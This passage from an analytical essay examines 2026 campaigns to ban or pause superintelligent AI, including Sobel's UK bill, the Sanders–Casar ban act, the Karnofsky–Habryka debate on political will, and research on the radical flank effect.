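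Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and to seek a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They were about 5% of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower national security measures.

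The subject kept moving up the political agenda. Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026) described the debate scheduled for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. On 30 November Burnham said that nations must agree on the core principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

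ControlAI can reasonably claim some credit for a prime minister talking like this, since its staff had briefed previous prime ministers or their advisers and many of his colleagues. But the evidence Burnham read out came from UK AISI, which works with the labs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript, in which Burnham quotes a letter from UK AISI about companies using AI to build their next models.

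### Sanders's bills

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres, to allow time for federal safeguards (Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). The bill's findings, published by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quote the labs' leaders. Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, and Dario Amodei had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if a similar condition were met.

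On 3 September Sanders went further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so. He and Representative Greg Casar released the bill on 23 September. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

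The bill combines an abolitionist ban with a licensing system that many reformists would like, and the boundary between the two is unclear. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This definition is looser than the usual one and, read literally, might cover models that companies already sell, so a permanent ban could reach much further than its name suggests.

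Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It began with two progressive sponsors, whereas the FRONTIER Act had started with three from each party. That same week, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

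Reformist work helped Sanders make his case. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes the promises that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made to stop if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as holding them to their word. It adds that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour those promises. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training two weeks earlier. Lab employees also endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

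### The money and staff behind the campaigns

Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work in November 2026, more than ControlAI's whole team. The campaigners also face much richer opponents, such as Leading the Future, which has $125 million.

The Future of Life Institute is an exception. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. But the institute also pays for research, grades the labs and campaigns for ordinary regulation, so only part of that money counts as spending on the campaign for a halt. Nobody has published total spending for the abolitionist side, so a claim that it achieved more per dollar than the reformists would be a guess.

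### Karnofsky and Habryka on political will

In February 2026, after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, Holden Karnofsky and Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong about what the record showed about political will. They also disagreed over whether the pledge had been a promise.

Karnofsky admitted that there had been much less political will to slow AI down for safety than he had hoped, and that some of the founding hopes of RSPs now looked untenable. But he thought this was "an even bigger update away from 'pause now' movements." He had seen laws that required companies to report large training runs, but almost no appetite for limiting their size. If politicians wouldn't accept a conditional pause, he saw even less reason to expect them to accept an immediate one.

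Habryka answered that political will was close to what he had expected in 2023, maybe a little above it. He had never thought a short pause would achieve much by itself, but he would have supported one because it would have made later pauses more likely. He would have chosen to halt at about the level of capability he expected in early 2027. He also blamed how the safety community had divided its effort, saying that most of its talent and funding had gone into evaluations and conditional commitments instead of telling policymakers that AI was already moving too fast.

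A reader objected that this left out a lot of technical work on misalignment. Habryka then estimated that conditional plans had taken up around 60% of talent and funding. A METR employee replied that only two or three of its staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another reader recognised about half of METR's staff as people who had been around AI safety for years and would probably have worked on something related otherwise. These two counts measure different things, and neither shows how many of the staff would have campaigned for a halt.

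Habryka's point about resources is a good excuse for the campaigns' small results, but it doesn't show that more money would have brought success. His claim about what he expected has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's unrecorded predictions, because he made it in 2026, after the fact. Another participant pointed out that political will partly depends on what the labs say. If Anthropic's leaders had spent 2023 to 2025 telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable, there might have been more support for one.

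The events of September 2026 made Karnofsky's February assessment look premature. Within three weeks, lab leaders endorsed a slower pace, dozens of British lawmakers asked for a ban, and a US senator released a bill containing one. By early December, the draft SAFE AI Act also included a power to limit how fast capabilities grow, which is close to the direct limit Karnofsky had seen almost no appetite for.

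But he was right about which kind of proposal would go further. The bills with support from both parties rely on testing, outside evaluators and powers to block particular models, and none would stop frontier development outright. The timing also fits what he expected in 2023, that people who disagree about AI risk could agree to act once the danger became visible. An attack on Hugging Face, rather than the capability tests he and METR had relied on, made the danger visible, and this accident helped both men's plans.

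### The radical flank effect

Even a campaign with no chance of winning could help less ambitious reformers. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. When one part of a movement demands something drastic or uses disruptive tactics, officials and the public may find the moderate part more reasonable by comparison. The effect can also hurt moderates if people judge the whole movement by its most extreme members.

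The best experimental evidence comes from Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg's *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Across two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, 2,772 people read about a moderate group alongside another group from the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, but not when it only had a radical agenda.

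A study of a real protest had a similar result. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The increase is small, and because the study had no comparison group, other news that month could explain some of it.

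Moderates may gain money as well as approval. Herbert Haines (1984) studied the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that the moderate ones received more as other groups became more radical. Violence can instead reduce support. Omar Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, used rainfall in April 1968 to separate the effect of violent protests from local conditions that might have caused them. He estimated that the protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points.

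Most campaigners for an AI halt have a radical agenda but conventional tactics, such as petitions, briefings and bills. (A small group called Stop AI has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested some of its members.) If Simpson and his colleagues' result carries over, these campaigners should do little to make moderates more popular. But the experiments measured public sympathy, and a company that fears a ban might accept regulation it would otherwise fight, whatever the public thinks of the people demanding the ban.

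Some events in September 2026 hint at this. Berkowitz, who thought lab leaders might be slowing down to avoid a crackdown, called Sanders's push the "more extreme alternative". The British government declined the ban but said it was looking at narrower measures. Neither example shows that the radical proposal caused the moderate one. Common Dreams reports that two other members of Congress introduced a bill for voluntary standards on AI agents the same day Sanders announced his ban, so they must have been preparing it already.

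There is also little sign that the ban discredited moderates. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", and federal proposals became stronger over the next two months. The moderates' praise for RSPs, which Leahy and Gabe complained about in 2023, may have hurt the abolitionists more than the ban hurt moderates.

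How much a positive effect would matter depends on what someone thinks regulation can do. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of winning a ban and raises the chance of a strong testing law from 20% to 25% (all invented figures). A reformist could easily see the extra five percentage points as the campaign's main achievement. Yudkowsky and Soares would value them much less, because they expect a superintelligence to kill everyone even if it had been tested and licensed.

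Researchers could test for the effect fairly cheaply by showing some legislative staff a testing bill alone and others the same bill next to Sanders's, then comparing how many in each group would recommend the testing bill.
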